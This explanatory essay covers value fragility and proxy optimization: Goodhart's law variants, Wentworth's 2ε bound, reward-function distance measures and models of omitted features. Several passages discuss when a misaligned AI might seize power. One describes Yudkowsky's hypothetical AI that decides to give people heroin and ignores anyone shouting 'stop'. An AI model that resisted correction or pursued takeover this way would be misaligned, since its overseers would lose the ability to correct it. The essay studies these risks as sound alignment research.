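# Is an approximate objective safe for AI if it generalizes well? Value fragility and the limits of proxies

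## What does it mean to say that value is fragile?

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimized intensely for values slightly different from one's own would be worth very little by one's own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularized the idea in 2009, and it has influenced much thinking about advanced AI since. If it is true, anyone who gives a machine great power must also give it almost exactly the right goals, because slightly wrong goals would be about as bad as very wrong ones. In 2022 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied briefly that an approximate goal is safe to pursue if the approximation stays good in unfamiliar situations. This reply helps in practice only if someone can find such an approximation.

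### A factory that makes nails

An old story about a Soviet nail factory, which Wentworth retells in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), illustrates the main concepts in this debate. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, and within a few years it was making huge quantities of tiny nails, more like thumbtacks, that were of little use. So the planners rewarded total weight instead, and got nails like lumps of steel. The story is probably part legend; the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* ran a cartoon of a proud manager whose record output was one gigantic nail on a crane.

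The planners wanted nails that builders could use. That is the true objective, written u, which gives every possible outcome a value. They had no practical way to measure usefulness, so they rewarded a proxy, written v, which is something that someone optimizes in place of the true objective. Proxies are common. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research.

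The approximation error is the gap between v and u at a given outcome, and it can be tiny at one outcome and enormous at another. Suppose a ton of steel makes 100,000 ordinary nails or a million tacks. Among factories that make ordinary nails, the number of nails produced is an excellent guide to their value, since twice as many nails give builders about twice the benefit. If a factory makes tacks instead, the same steel yields ten times the count, but the benefit drops to almost nothing.

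The planners had only seen ordinary factories. In machine learning, the cases people train a system on make up its training distribution, and cases unlike the ones they trained or checked it on are out of distribution. A proxy or a trained system generalizes if it stays accurate, or keeps behaving as its makers intended, out of distribution. The million tacks were out of distribution for the planners' rule of thumb that more nails mean more building, and the nail count did not generalize to them.

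Nobody would have found this out if the manager had kept making the same nails instead of searching for ways to raise the count. Optimization pressure is how strongly such a search favours high-scoring options, for example how many designs the manager compares before picking the one with the highest count. A little of it probably helped the builders by reducing idle machine time and wasted steel. Past some point, the count kept rising while usefulness fell, which is called overoptimization. Mild optimization would mean trying to do well on the quota without seeking out the highest-scoring design available.

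AI developers are in much the same position as the planners. They cannot write down u, so they commonly collect people's ratings of a system's outputs, train a second network (a reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the system to get high scores from it. Wentworth describes two sources of error. The raters may rate bad things as good, so that training favours whatever looks good to them. Even if the ratings are perfect, the system may learn a goal that matches them only in training. He compares this second failure to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced a species that uses condoms. He grants that neither error is obviously very bad in conditions close to training, but both become bad when something optimizes hard for the flawed target.

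### Yudkowsky's thesis

Yudkowsky (2009) put the claim in its strongest form in *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morals reliably and in detail, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". He did not need the future to look human. He said he would be happy with a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to empathize with, and that this is how things look if they go right. He expected the future to be dull if human morals were not passed on in this way.

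Yudkowsky's examples each take a mind with nearly all of human value and remove one piece. A mind without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, might find a single highly optimized experience and replay it forever. A mind without the idea that feelings should be about something real might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Philosophers call this the experience machine, a device that gives the feeling of a good life to people who aren't living one. In the last example, a machine with every value except that of conscious experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admitted he wasn't certain this was possible. He claimed that more than one possible omission is fatal, but not that every one is.

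Yudkowsky argued that even a very intelligent mind would not notice a mistake here, because by its own standards it has not made one. He thought human boredom was a particular product of evolution, and that most possible goal-directed minds would explore only as much as efficiency requires, then spend the rest of their time exploiting the best option they had found. A paperclip maximizer, his stock example of an AI with an alien goal, picks whatever action leads to the most paperclips, and nothing in the world pushes it back towards novelty or friendship. He said the full defence relied on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, so the essay states this conclusion more than it argues for it.

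The examples also support less than readers often take from them. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith passes on the researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are all rather specific sorts of "slightly different". Each deletes a whole component of value. Elsewhere Yudkowsky made the broader claim that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, value would fall off rapidly. A story about a missing component does not establish that. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends endorse endless repeated bliss, or life in an experience machine, so they would not see two of the three disasters as disasters.

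Forethought's more recent *No Easy Eutopia* makes a related argument without deleting any component of value. It models the value of the future as a product of many factors, so a future can do well on average across them and still lose most of the value that was possible. With ten factors, each at 90 per cent of its best, the product is about 35 per cent of the maximum. Few possible futures are therefore close to the best, but people could still reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common because people designed them to fly, even though very few arrangements of metal can.

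### A more exact version

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to make this claim precise using two agents, A and B, whose values on reflection differ slightly. Values on reflection are what someone would value after ideal deliberation, a notion Carlsmith calls "ambiguous and fraught". Value fragility is the claim that B should by default expect to find little of worth in a future shaped by very intense optimization for A's values. This applies to any two such agents, so if small differences ruin an AI's ideal future for humans, they may equally ruin the humans' ideal future for the AI.

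Carlsmith gives several exceptions to the claim in this general form, so fragility is at most a default. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content in a world built by a paperclip maximizer, though the maximizer would not be content in a world built by that person. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may not object to a universe of rocks. And if A gives some intrinsic weight to how things go for B, A's optimization can serve B's interests too.

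People often confuse the claim that value is fragile with the claim that careful reflection would lead even similar people to different values. Imagine two sisters with slightly different moral feelings. They might reach identical values through reflection, and then neither would have reason to fear the other's ideal future, even if value is fragile. Or they might end up with slightly different values, and each might still be delighted with the other's ideal future. Each sister has reason to dread the other's utopia only if their values still differ after reflection and value is also fragile. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often converge on the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

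Value fragility bears most directly on what the world would be worth after an AI seized power, and it does not predict that one will. If an AI could take over very easily, by many different routes, it might do so for the last 1 per cent of what it could want, even if a human-run world already gave it the other 99 per cent. The argument that it would take over in that case does not need fragility. Perfect values would not rule out takeover either, since one approach to alignment that Yudkowsky has described is a machine that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and then runs everything without accepting human correction. Fragility matters more to the AI's incentives when takeover is difficult and risky, because an AI that expects a human-run future to be nearly worthless by its own standards has more reason to gamble.

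The danger from a slightly wrong goal also depends on how intensely the AI optimizes for it. Even weak optimization for paperclips produces little that humans care about, but, as Carlsmith says, paperclips are much more than slightly different from human values. He thinks some degree of extreme optimization is needed before an AI with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness and honesty behaves differently from one with the right idea, and he leaves open how much. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* identifies a related ambiguity in claims that optimizing for a wrong goal is dangerous. They can mean that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization, which may vary from goal to goal, or, much more strongly, that a single amount is dangerous for every wrong goal, however small the error.

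### Goodhart's law

The underlying observation comes from economics. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern that has held so far is likely to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". Most people know the 1997 wording by Strathern, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote in *Goodhart's Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, building on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

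Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose v equals u plus random error. Choosing the option with the highest v then selects partly for high u and partly for lucky error. If u and the error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, an option with v = 10 has an expected u of 5, because on average half of its score is error. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6'3". Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign kind, and also the hardest to avoid. It is benign because the option with the highest v is still the best bet. An option with v = 12 has an expected u of 6, compared with 5 for the option with v = 10.

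In extremal Goodhart, the link between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a geometric picture, in which every option is a point in a cloud, with the proxy v on the horizontal axis and the goal u on the vertical. High v usually goes with high u, but the limits of what is possible cut the cloud off in a circle around its centre. Picking the point with the highest v from a handful tends to give a good u as well, but with enough points to choose from, the pick will eventually land near the far right edge of the circle, where v is as large as it can be and u is only average. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen in practice. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world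 may work differently at extreme values, as when the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to achieve a goal by changing a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, someone might notice that tall people are good at basketball and take up basketball in order to grow. Similarly, a teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without improving learning.

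Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent who has their own goals and knows what the measure is. For example, aspiring professional basketball players can lie about their height. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant repeat with some caution, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding them.

The nail factory is the same kind of case as the cobras, because the manager was responding to an incentive. But a computer program that tried out nail designs and kept whichever gave the highest count would also have arrived at tacks, and that would be a case of extremal Goodhart. Carlsmith considers the extremal kind the most relevant to value fragility.

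### Wentworth's reply and the objection to it

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argued that crude proxies fail under heavy optimization pressure, so alignment needs mathematical formulations robust enough to survive it. He called these "True Names". His example was a secure device that leaks a radio signal. If engineers ensure only that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever adversary can still extract information using subtler statistics. If the leak has zero mutual information with those signals, meaning no statistical dependence, the adversary can extract nothing. A reader objected in the comments that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is zero, and that in a real device it might be very small but would never be zero.

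Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems "are about generalization, not approximation". If the proxy v is within a small distance of the true objective u at every possible outcome, then maximizing v achieves a value of u within twice that distance of the best possible. A disaster therefore requires v to be badly wrong somewhere. In real cases, he wrote, the proxy works within some region but stops being even a decent approximation well outside it. He concluded, "So approximations are fine, so long as they generalize well." In 2024 he posted the same comment under Carlsmith's essay, as a key point he thought the essay was missing.

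The reply depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is slightly wrong in that it lacks only one value. But if we compare how it scores each outcome, as Wentworth does, it is about as wrong as it could be, because it gives its top score to an eternity of one repeated experience, which Yudkowsky would rate as nearly worthless.

The main objection is to the condition "so long as they generalize well", not to the arithmetic. People can check a proxy only on the cases they have, and a powerful optimizer goes beyond those cases. Wentworth writes in the post itself that "optimization by default pushes things into new regimes". Carlsmith explains the worry in *An even deeper atheism*. Two objectives may agree well within a restricted set of options, but extreme optimization searches much harder through a much larger set. If the agreement breaks down there, the option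 with the highest v is no better by u than one drawn at random. On this view, the condition requires a proxy to be accurate where it is least likely to be. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

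## Is a proxy safe to maximize if it is close to the true objective everywhere?

Yes, a proxy is safe to maximize if its score for every reachable outcome is within a small amount of the true value. Wentworth proves this in three steps, using only addition and subtraction.

### The basic bound

Suppose an optimizer can bring about any outcome in some set, and the proxy v is within ε (epsilon, some small number) of the true objective u at every one of them. Let a be the outcome with the highest true value and b the outcome with the highest proxy score. An optimizer that maximizes v chooses b. Then:

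1. u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε, because v overrates b by at most ε.
2. v(b) ≥ v(a), because b has the highest proxy score.
3. v(a) ≥ u(a) − ε, because v underrates a by at most ε.

Together these give u(b) ≥ u(a) − 2ε. The optimizer loses at most twice the worst error, up to ε because v may be too high for the outcome it chooses and up to ε because v may be too low for the outcome it should have chosen.

Suppose a factory has to choose among four nail designs, and its proxy is never off by more than 2 points out of 100.

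| Design | True value u | Proxy score v | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| 2 | 88 | 87 | −1 |
| 3 | 87 | 89 | +2 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The factory picks design 3 and loses 3 points, which is within the limit of 4. A design needs a proxy score of at least 88 to be picked, and the proxy can exceed its true value by at most 2, so the factory cannot pick design 4 or any other design worth less than 86. No smaller limit would hold in general. If design 3 were worth 86.1 and scored 88.1, the factory would still pick it and lose 3.9 points.

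The proof does not depend on how hard the optimizer searches. The bound is the same whether the factory compares four designs or four trillion, as long as the proxy is within 2 points of the true score on all of them. If the search stops early, at a design whose proxy score is δ (delta) below the highest, the loss is at most 2ε + δ. The bound also holds when choices have uncertain results, because the average error over possible outcomes cannot exceed the worst error.

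For Wentworth's secure device, this means that the mutual information only has to be close to zero. The reader who raised the problem replied that a finite sample cannot establish that either. This is an objection to how people could check a proxy, and it does not affect the proof.

### Decisions made over time

Most systems make many decisions in a row. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, designers usually reward each step separately and add up the rewards, counting each step γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

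Suppose the proxy reward is off by at most 0.01 at each step. Whatever the system does, the errors over a whole sequence add up to at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. Each policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do in every situation, counts as one option in the basic proof. Its proxy total is within 1 of its true total, so the policy with the highest proxy total falls at most 2 short of the best true total, out of a possible 100. In general, if the per-step error is at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A longer horizon raises the maximum error and the possible reward by the same factor, so the maximum loss stays the same share of the possible reward.

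Researchers routinely use results like this. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) includes a proof that the best totals attainable under two reward functions differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This is half the figure above because it compares each optimal policy's total under its own reward function and doesn't measure how well the proxy's policy does under the true one. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) has a lemma that policies optimal for slightly altered rewards remain near-optimal for the original rewards. The lemma is used to justify deliberately altering the rewards in one of the paper's proofs.

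Errors compound much more if the system instead estimates how good each situation is in the long run and takes whichever action looks best one step ahead, as many systems do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a theorem that Singh and Yee published in 1994. If the estimate is within ε of the truth in every situation, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A small error can lead the system to choose a slightly worse action, and this can happen again at every later step. In the survey's example, which corresponds to γ = 0.99, a system with a 1 per cent error in its estimate loses at most 198 per cent of the value. The survey describes this bound as pessimistic but finite. But if rewards are never negative, the loss can't exceed 100 per cent, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 2 per cent, the estimate would have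 to be accurate to about 0.01 per cent.

### What the bound assumes

ε is the largest error, not the average one. If the proxy in the table gave design 4 a score of 95, the factory would choose it and lose 50 points, even if the proxy were perfect on a million other designs.

ε is also the worst error over every outcome the optimizer can reach, including outcomes nobody has thought of. Let u be the number of usable nails the Soviet factory makes and v the number of nails it reports. While the factory can make only ordinary nails, v might be off by at most 1,000 in 100,000, so maximizing v would lose at most 2,000 usable nails. Once it can make a million tacks that nobody can use, v can be off by a million and the bound of two million is useless, even though the definitions of u and v have not changed. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky notes that a more powerful AI searches a larger space and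 has more opportunity to find errors. Greater capability can therefore loosen the bound, because adding options can raise ε but never lower it.

Removing options can expose an existing error in a proxy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the system goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. Suppose the user values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, while the system scores them 10, 0 and 6. The proxy was always off by 6 at both B and C, but the system's choices could not have revealed this while A was available.

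Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require a small worst-case error. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how well they correlate on a chosen sample of steps. The loss is at most proportional to this distance times a factor K, which depends on how much more often an optimized policy takes a given step than that step appears in the sample. If the policy spends all its time on a step that makes up a millionth of the sample, K is a million. Giving all steps equal weight in the sample keeps K below a fixed limit, but that limit is 10 million in a world with 1,000 situations and 10 actions. So a small average error can replace a small worst-case error only if the steps an optimized policy takes are already common in the sample.

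The error must also be small compared with the difference in value between good and bad outcomes. If 0 stands for a worthless future and 100 for the best possible one, a proxy with ε = 1 gives a strong guarantee and a proxy with ε = 50 gives none. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which the true objective is any objective with all its values multiplied by a tiny number, and the proxy is that scaled objective with the sign reversed. The two are very close at every outcome, but they rank all outcomes in opposite orders, so maximizing the proxy picks the worst one available. The 2ε bound still holds, because the best and worst outcomes are no more than ε apart.

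### Overrating and underrating

The proof works as long as v does not overrate the chosen outcome, b, by much or underrate the best outcome by much, even if it badly underrates all the others. So it is enough that v never overrates any outcome by more than ε and underrates some good option, g, by at most δ. Then u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ v(g) − ε ≥ u(g) − δ − ε, so b is at most δ + ε worse than g.

Suppose the factory replaces its proxy with a very cautious one that scores design 1 at 88 and every other design at 0. This proxy is off by 88 points at design 2, so the basic bound allows a loss of 176 points on a 100-point scale. But the proxy doesn't overrate any design, and it underrates design 1 by only 2 points, so the weaker condition guarantees a loss of at most 2. The factory picks design 1 and loses nothing.

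Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound of this one-sided form for any set of options and any proxy, and show that it is tight. They apply it to systems that must learn from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying anything new. A system that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value may need data about every possible policy before anyone can guarantee a good result. Data about one good policy can be enough if the system first lowers each estimate according to its uncertainty. This lowers the good policy's estimate too, which doubles the part of the bound that comes from uncertainty about that policy.

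Buckman and colleagues expect systems that take their estimates at face value to do nearly as badly on most real problems as in the worst case. Good policies are rare and most policies have little data, so some bad policy is likely to get a very high estimate by accident. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the same advantage of caution. If a system maximizes a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value very probably exceeds, its guarantee is weakened only by how far that bound underestimates the best policy.

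*Goodhart's Curse* gives an example of how much caution can help. Five actions are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, with a standard deviation of 100 for the errors. The estimates are all unbiased, but an optimizer that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about nine times in ten. If it first lowers each estimate by two standard deviations of that estimate's error, it will pick a bad one about one time in twenty.

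That works only if the optimizer knows how large its errors might be. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose makers define human values by reference to human brains, but get the definition wrong. While the AI knows little about brains, it is cautious and treats people's warnings as evidence about what they value. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, under the definition, the best thing to do is to give people heroin. It now ignores anyone who shouts "stop", because it was uncertain only about what the definition implied, and the scan has removed that uncertainty. It never doubted the definition itself, which is where the mistake was. Yudkowsky adds that an AI cautious enough never to underestimate this kind of error might never act at all.

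### Close by what measure?

The 2ε bound depends on how much u and v differ in the value they assign to the same outcome. Two objectives can differ greatly in this respect even if they are similar in others. "Make as many nails as possible" and "make as many useful nails as possible" differ by one word. They may also seem close in human concepts, since people think of a tack as a sort of small nail, and a neural network might represent them as nearly identical lists of numbers. But they can still assign very different values to a million tacks.

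Wentworth made a similar point in a comment on Katja Grace's 2019 post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* Grace doubted that even a tiny distance between a description of value and what is truly good would mean losing everything. Wentworth replied that "distance" is undefined until someone specifies how to measure it. Things that people consider similar might usually have similar value, in which case value would not be very fragile in terms of human concepts. But an AI might group things differently, and two estimates of human value that are close together in its representation could be disastrously different for a human. He thought that value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures, and that "we don't even know what the relevant distance metric is".

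Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the discussion and thought that both Grace and her commenters had left out something essential. He defines fragility as how much worse the outcome gets when someone slightly changes the goals of the most powerful agents, given how the rest of the world works. Two people could agree exactly on how far an AI's values are from human ones and still disagree about whether value is fragile, if one imagines a single AI that quickly takes over and maximizes its objective and the other imagines many limited systems that develop slowly, with incentives that keep them roughly in line.

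Wentworth answered that it was useful to leave such details out. If researchers could establish whether value is fragile under each measure of distance, they could reuse the answers in every scenario and would only need to decide which measure applies. If one AI takes over suddenly, the relevant measure probably depends on what that AI treats as similar. In a world of competing AI-run companies, it might depend on economic results such as profit. Turner asked whether we still have to consider how the changes to the goals come about. Wentworth thought not, because once we know the changes, we can ask whether value survives them.

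By the end they had agreed on how to pose the question. An agent's choices lead to states of the world, and u assigns a value to each state. How the world works determines which states the agent can reach. Which changes to u still lead an optimizer to a state whose value under the original u is close to the highest reachable? Changes of at most ε at every state are one answer, though Turner was not sure there were good theorems to find beyond that.

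Work on reward functions has since supplied a measure of closeness, and it supports part of each position. Skalse and colleagues looked for a measure of distance that is small exactly when maximizing one reward function in place of another does little harm. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the assigned values enormously without changing how policies rank, so the difference in values cannot serve as this measure. Their STARC measures first remove differences that cannot affect the ranking, such as a bonus for entering a situation that a penalty for leaving it cancels. They then rescale both functions to a common size and compare what remains.

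Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Each bound is a constant times this distance. Any other measure that gives both kinds of bound differs from theirs only by constant factors. So fragility can be stated relative to a distance, as Wentworth wanted. But the distance depends on how actions lead from one situation to the next, which fits Turner's view that fragility cannot be separated from how the world works. Gleave and colleagues explain why a measure that leaves this out could never bound the loss as well. If the world changes at random whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good, and even a completely wrong reward function does no harm.

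In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss. Two earlier measures each reached 0.78. One, proposed by Gleave and colleagues, ignores how the environment works, but the other takes it into account, so accounting for the environment cannot alone explain the improvement. Using any of these measures on a real proxy would require the true reward function for comparison.

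Whether a proxy counts as close also depends on which cases the comparison includes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats reward functions as vectors and measures the angle between them, giving equal weight to every combination of situation and action. Wentworth objected that in real examples of Goodhart's law, such as the reward for dead cobras, the proxy is not close to the goal at all. One of the researchers replied that such a proxy only seems close because people judge it on the cases that ordinary behaviour produces, in this example people killing wild snakes, and that it would not count as close if all cases had equal weight. Another commenter worried that two reward functions could count as close because they agree on a vast number of situations that almost never arise, even if they disagree on the few that do.

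### Steep and gentle directions

In his exchange with Turner, Wentworth also sketched what a more useful criterion might look like. In his model, the true objective is a hill whose summit is the best possible state of the world. The ground falls away steeply in some directions and gently in others, so if a proxy's summit is slightly out of place, how much value is lost depends on the direction of the error. Mathematically, the model approximates u near its maximum by a quadratic function, and the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives measure how sharply u curves in each direction.

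Suppose a world has two features, x and y, and the true objective is u = −(100x² + y²), which is highest, at 0, when x = y = 0. If the proxy is the same function shifted so that its maximum is at x = 0.1, y = 0, maximizing it lowers u by 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the maximum is at x = 0, y = 0.1 instead, u falls by only 0.1² = 0.01. With both mistakes together, u falls by 1.01. But if something outside the optimizer's control keeps x at 0, only the mistake in y has an effect, and u falls by 0.01. A small mistake in a feature like y lowers u only slightly, but many such mistakes can add up. A thousand features like y, each off by 0.1, would lower u by 10 in total.

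This model shows that the 2ε bound can be far too pessimistic. When the proxy is the same hill moved by 0.1 along x, the difference v − u is 20x − 1. For x between −1 and 1, the worst error is 21, so the bound allows a loss of 42, but the actual loss is 1. The largest errors are at the edges, where u and v are both so low that an optimizer would never choose those points. Accuracy everywhere is therefore sufficient to make a proxy safe to maximize, but not necessary.

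The example also supports Wentworth's point that fragility depends on how one measures distance. Suppose we measure x in units a tenth of the size, so that 0.1 becomes 1. Then u = −(x² + y²), which falls equally fast in every direction from its peak. The mistake in x still lowers u by 1, but it now looks like a large mistake in an ordinary direction instead of a small mistake in a fragile one.

Wentworth said that the model has a very long list of problems. One is that a quadratic approximation describes u only near its maximum, so it helps only if the maximum of the proxy v is nearby. Further away, v may have a second, higher maximum where u is very low, as the nail count did at a million tacks.

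## What does leaving something out of the objective cost?

Each of Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value removes one part of human values, such as boredom or conscious experience. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of mistake mathematically. Resources in the model are limited, so an optimizer increases the things in its objective by taking resources from everything else. How much value this destroys depends on how far the omitted things can fall and on how the parts of value combine.

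### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. For a system that recommends videos, the features might be ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The true objective u rises with every feature. Increasing any feature while the others stay the same uses more resources, and the budget is limited. Each feature also has a minimum value. The designers can specify only some of the features, so the proxy v rises with those and does not depend on the rest.

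Suppose an optimizer has reached the state with the highest possible v, and some omitted feature is still above its floor. Then:

1. The optimizer can lower that feature slightly. This leaves v unchanged and frees some resources.
2. It can spend those resources on a feature that v includes, which raises v.

So v was not at its maximum. Every omitted feature must therefore be at its minimum in any state that maximizes v. This is true no matter how much people value the omitted features or what search method the optimizer uses.

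Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". If the omitted features matter little, giving them up may be the right choice. In their recommendation example, u is the sum of the four features, and the squares of the features can total at most 100. The best state has 5 of each feature, so u is 20. If no feature can go below zero, a proxy that includes only ad revenue and engagement leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so u is about 14.1. They also simulated a system that started with plenty of variety and well-being. Total value rose, levelled off and then fell quickly, ending below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

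The proof assumes that features only compete with one another for resources, but an omitted feature may help produce one that the proxy includes. Workers' health was not part of the nail factory's quota, but sick workers make fewer nails, so a manager who cared only about the count would still keep them fit enough to work. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's essay *On the fragility of values* similarly objected that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Armstrong answered that most things nobody aims for do not get made as by-products, just as industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. An omitted feature that does survive because it is useful is also kept only at the level that best serves the proxy.

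### An example with two features

Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The true objective is u = x + y. Neither feature can go below 0, and the budget constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before.

The best state splits the budget evenly, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and the total is about 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is v = x. The optimizer cuts y to 0, which still uses 1 of the 20 because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 19 for 2^x, so x is about 4.25. With y at 0, the total is also about 4.25, which is 36 per cent less than the best.

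| x | Highest affordable y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Most of the damage comes at the end, where the last quarter of a unit of x costs two whole units of y.

Whether maximizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. It loses 1.75 from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but gains 0.25 from (2, 2), which is worth 4. Stopping early, one of the remedies Neth considers, would be better even in the second case. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2) can use spare resources to raise x to 4 without touching y, which brings the total to 6. After that, it can raise x further only by taking from y, and the total falls to 4.25.

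### When is an omission harmful?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition under which leaving something out is sure to do harm. The condition is that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction eventually exceeds the resource limit or drops value below that level. They prove that under this condition, maximizing any proxy that omits a feature will push u below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. They also prove the converse, that this guarantee implies compactness.

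Compactness is enough because when the set of feasible states at or above a given level of value is compact, one state in it has the highest v. From there, the optimizer can lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy, which increases v further. The new state has a higher v than every state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, below the given level of value. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −100 instead of 0, the optimizer would lower it all the way to gain another 0.07 of x, and u would be about −96.

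Neth also gives a case where compactness fails and the omission does no harm. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of resources always does twice as much good when spent on y as on x, so the best plan is to give up x entirely, and optimizing the proxy does the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns rule out cases like this. If the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, the set is compact under some technical conditions.

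Neth thinks that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem shows only what would happen if the floor were low enough. The two-feature example satisfies the condition, but maximizing the proxy from (2, 2) still improves the true objective. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true objective u that can never fall below some level. Every state within the resource limit is then at least that good, including states with features as low as one likes, since the condition ignores the floors. The set is therefore unbounded and not compact. Yet omissions can still be harmful under such an objective, as Neth shows by putting x + y through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps every value to between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximizing x still leads to the corner.

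He proposes two conditions instead. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy sends all the omitted features to their floors, so it cannot reach a best state. This proves that the outcome falls short of the best, but not that it is worse than the starting state. Minimal Balance holds in the two-feature example wherever the optimizer starts, including at (2, 2).

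Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. The condition holds at (3, 3), where today's state is worth 6 and a feasible state with y = 0 is worth at most 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where today's state is worth only 4.

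The Actual Balance condition is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. The first theorem already proves that the omitted features end up at their floors, and the condition adds that this would be worse than the present. We therefore have to argue case by case that the condition holds. Neth's example is a university department that rewards publication counts. He argues that if its papers had no significance at all, no number of them could make its research more successful than it is now.

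Neither Minimal Balance nor Actual Balance determines how quickly value is lost or how much. Both depend only on how u ranks states, which Neth counts as an advantage, since people can accept them without believing that value has an exact numerical scale. But for the same reason, they can't be used to distinguish a catastrophe from a slight disappointment. With the sigmoid version of u, the best state scores 0.999 and the corner scores 0.986, so the omission lowers value by about 1 per cent instead of 36, yet this doesn't change whether either condition holds.

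### Including everything with the wrong weights

A proxy can include every feature people care about and still be unsafe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with each of these features but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it could still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

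They prove that every point on the frontier, the set of states where no feature can rise without another falling, maximizes some proxy of this kind. Maximizing the worst such proxy can therefore lead to the worst point on the frontier, but to nothing worse, because maximizing a proxy that rewards every feature never wastes resources.

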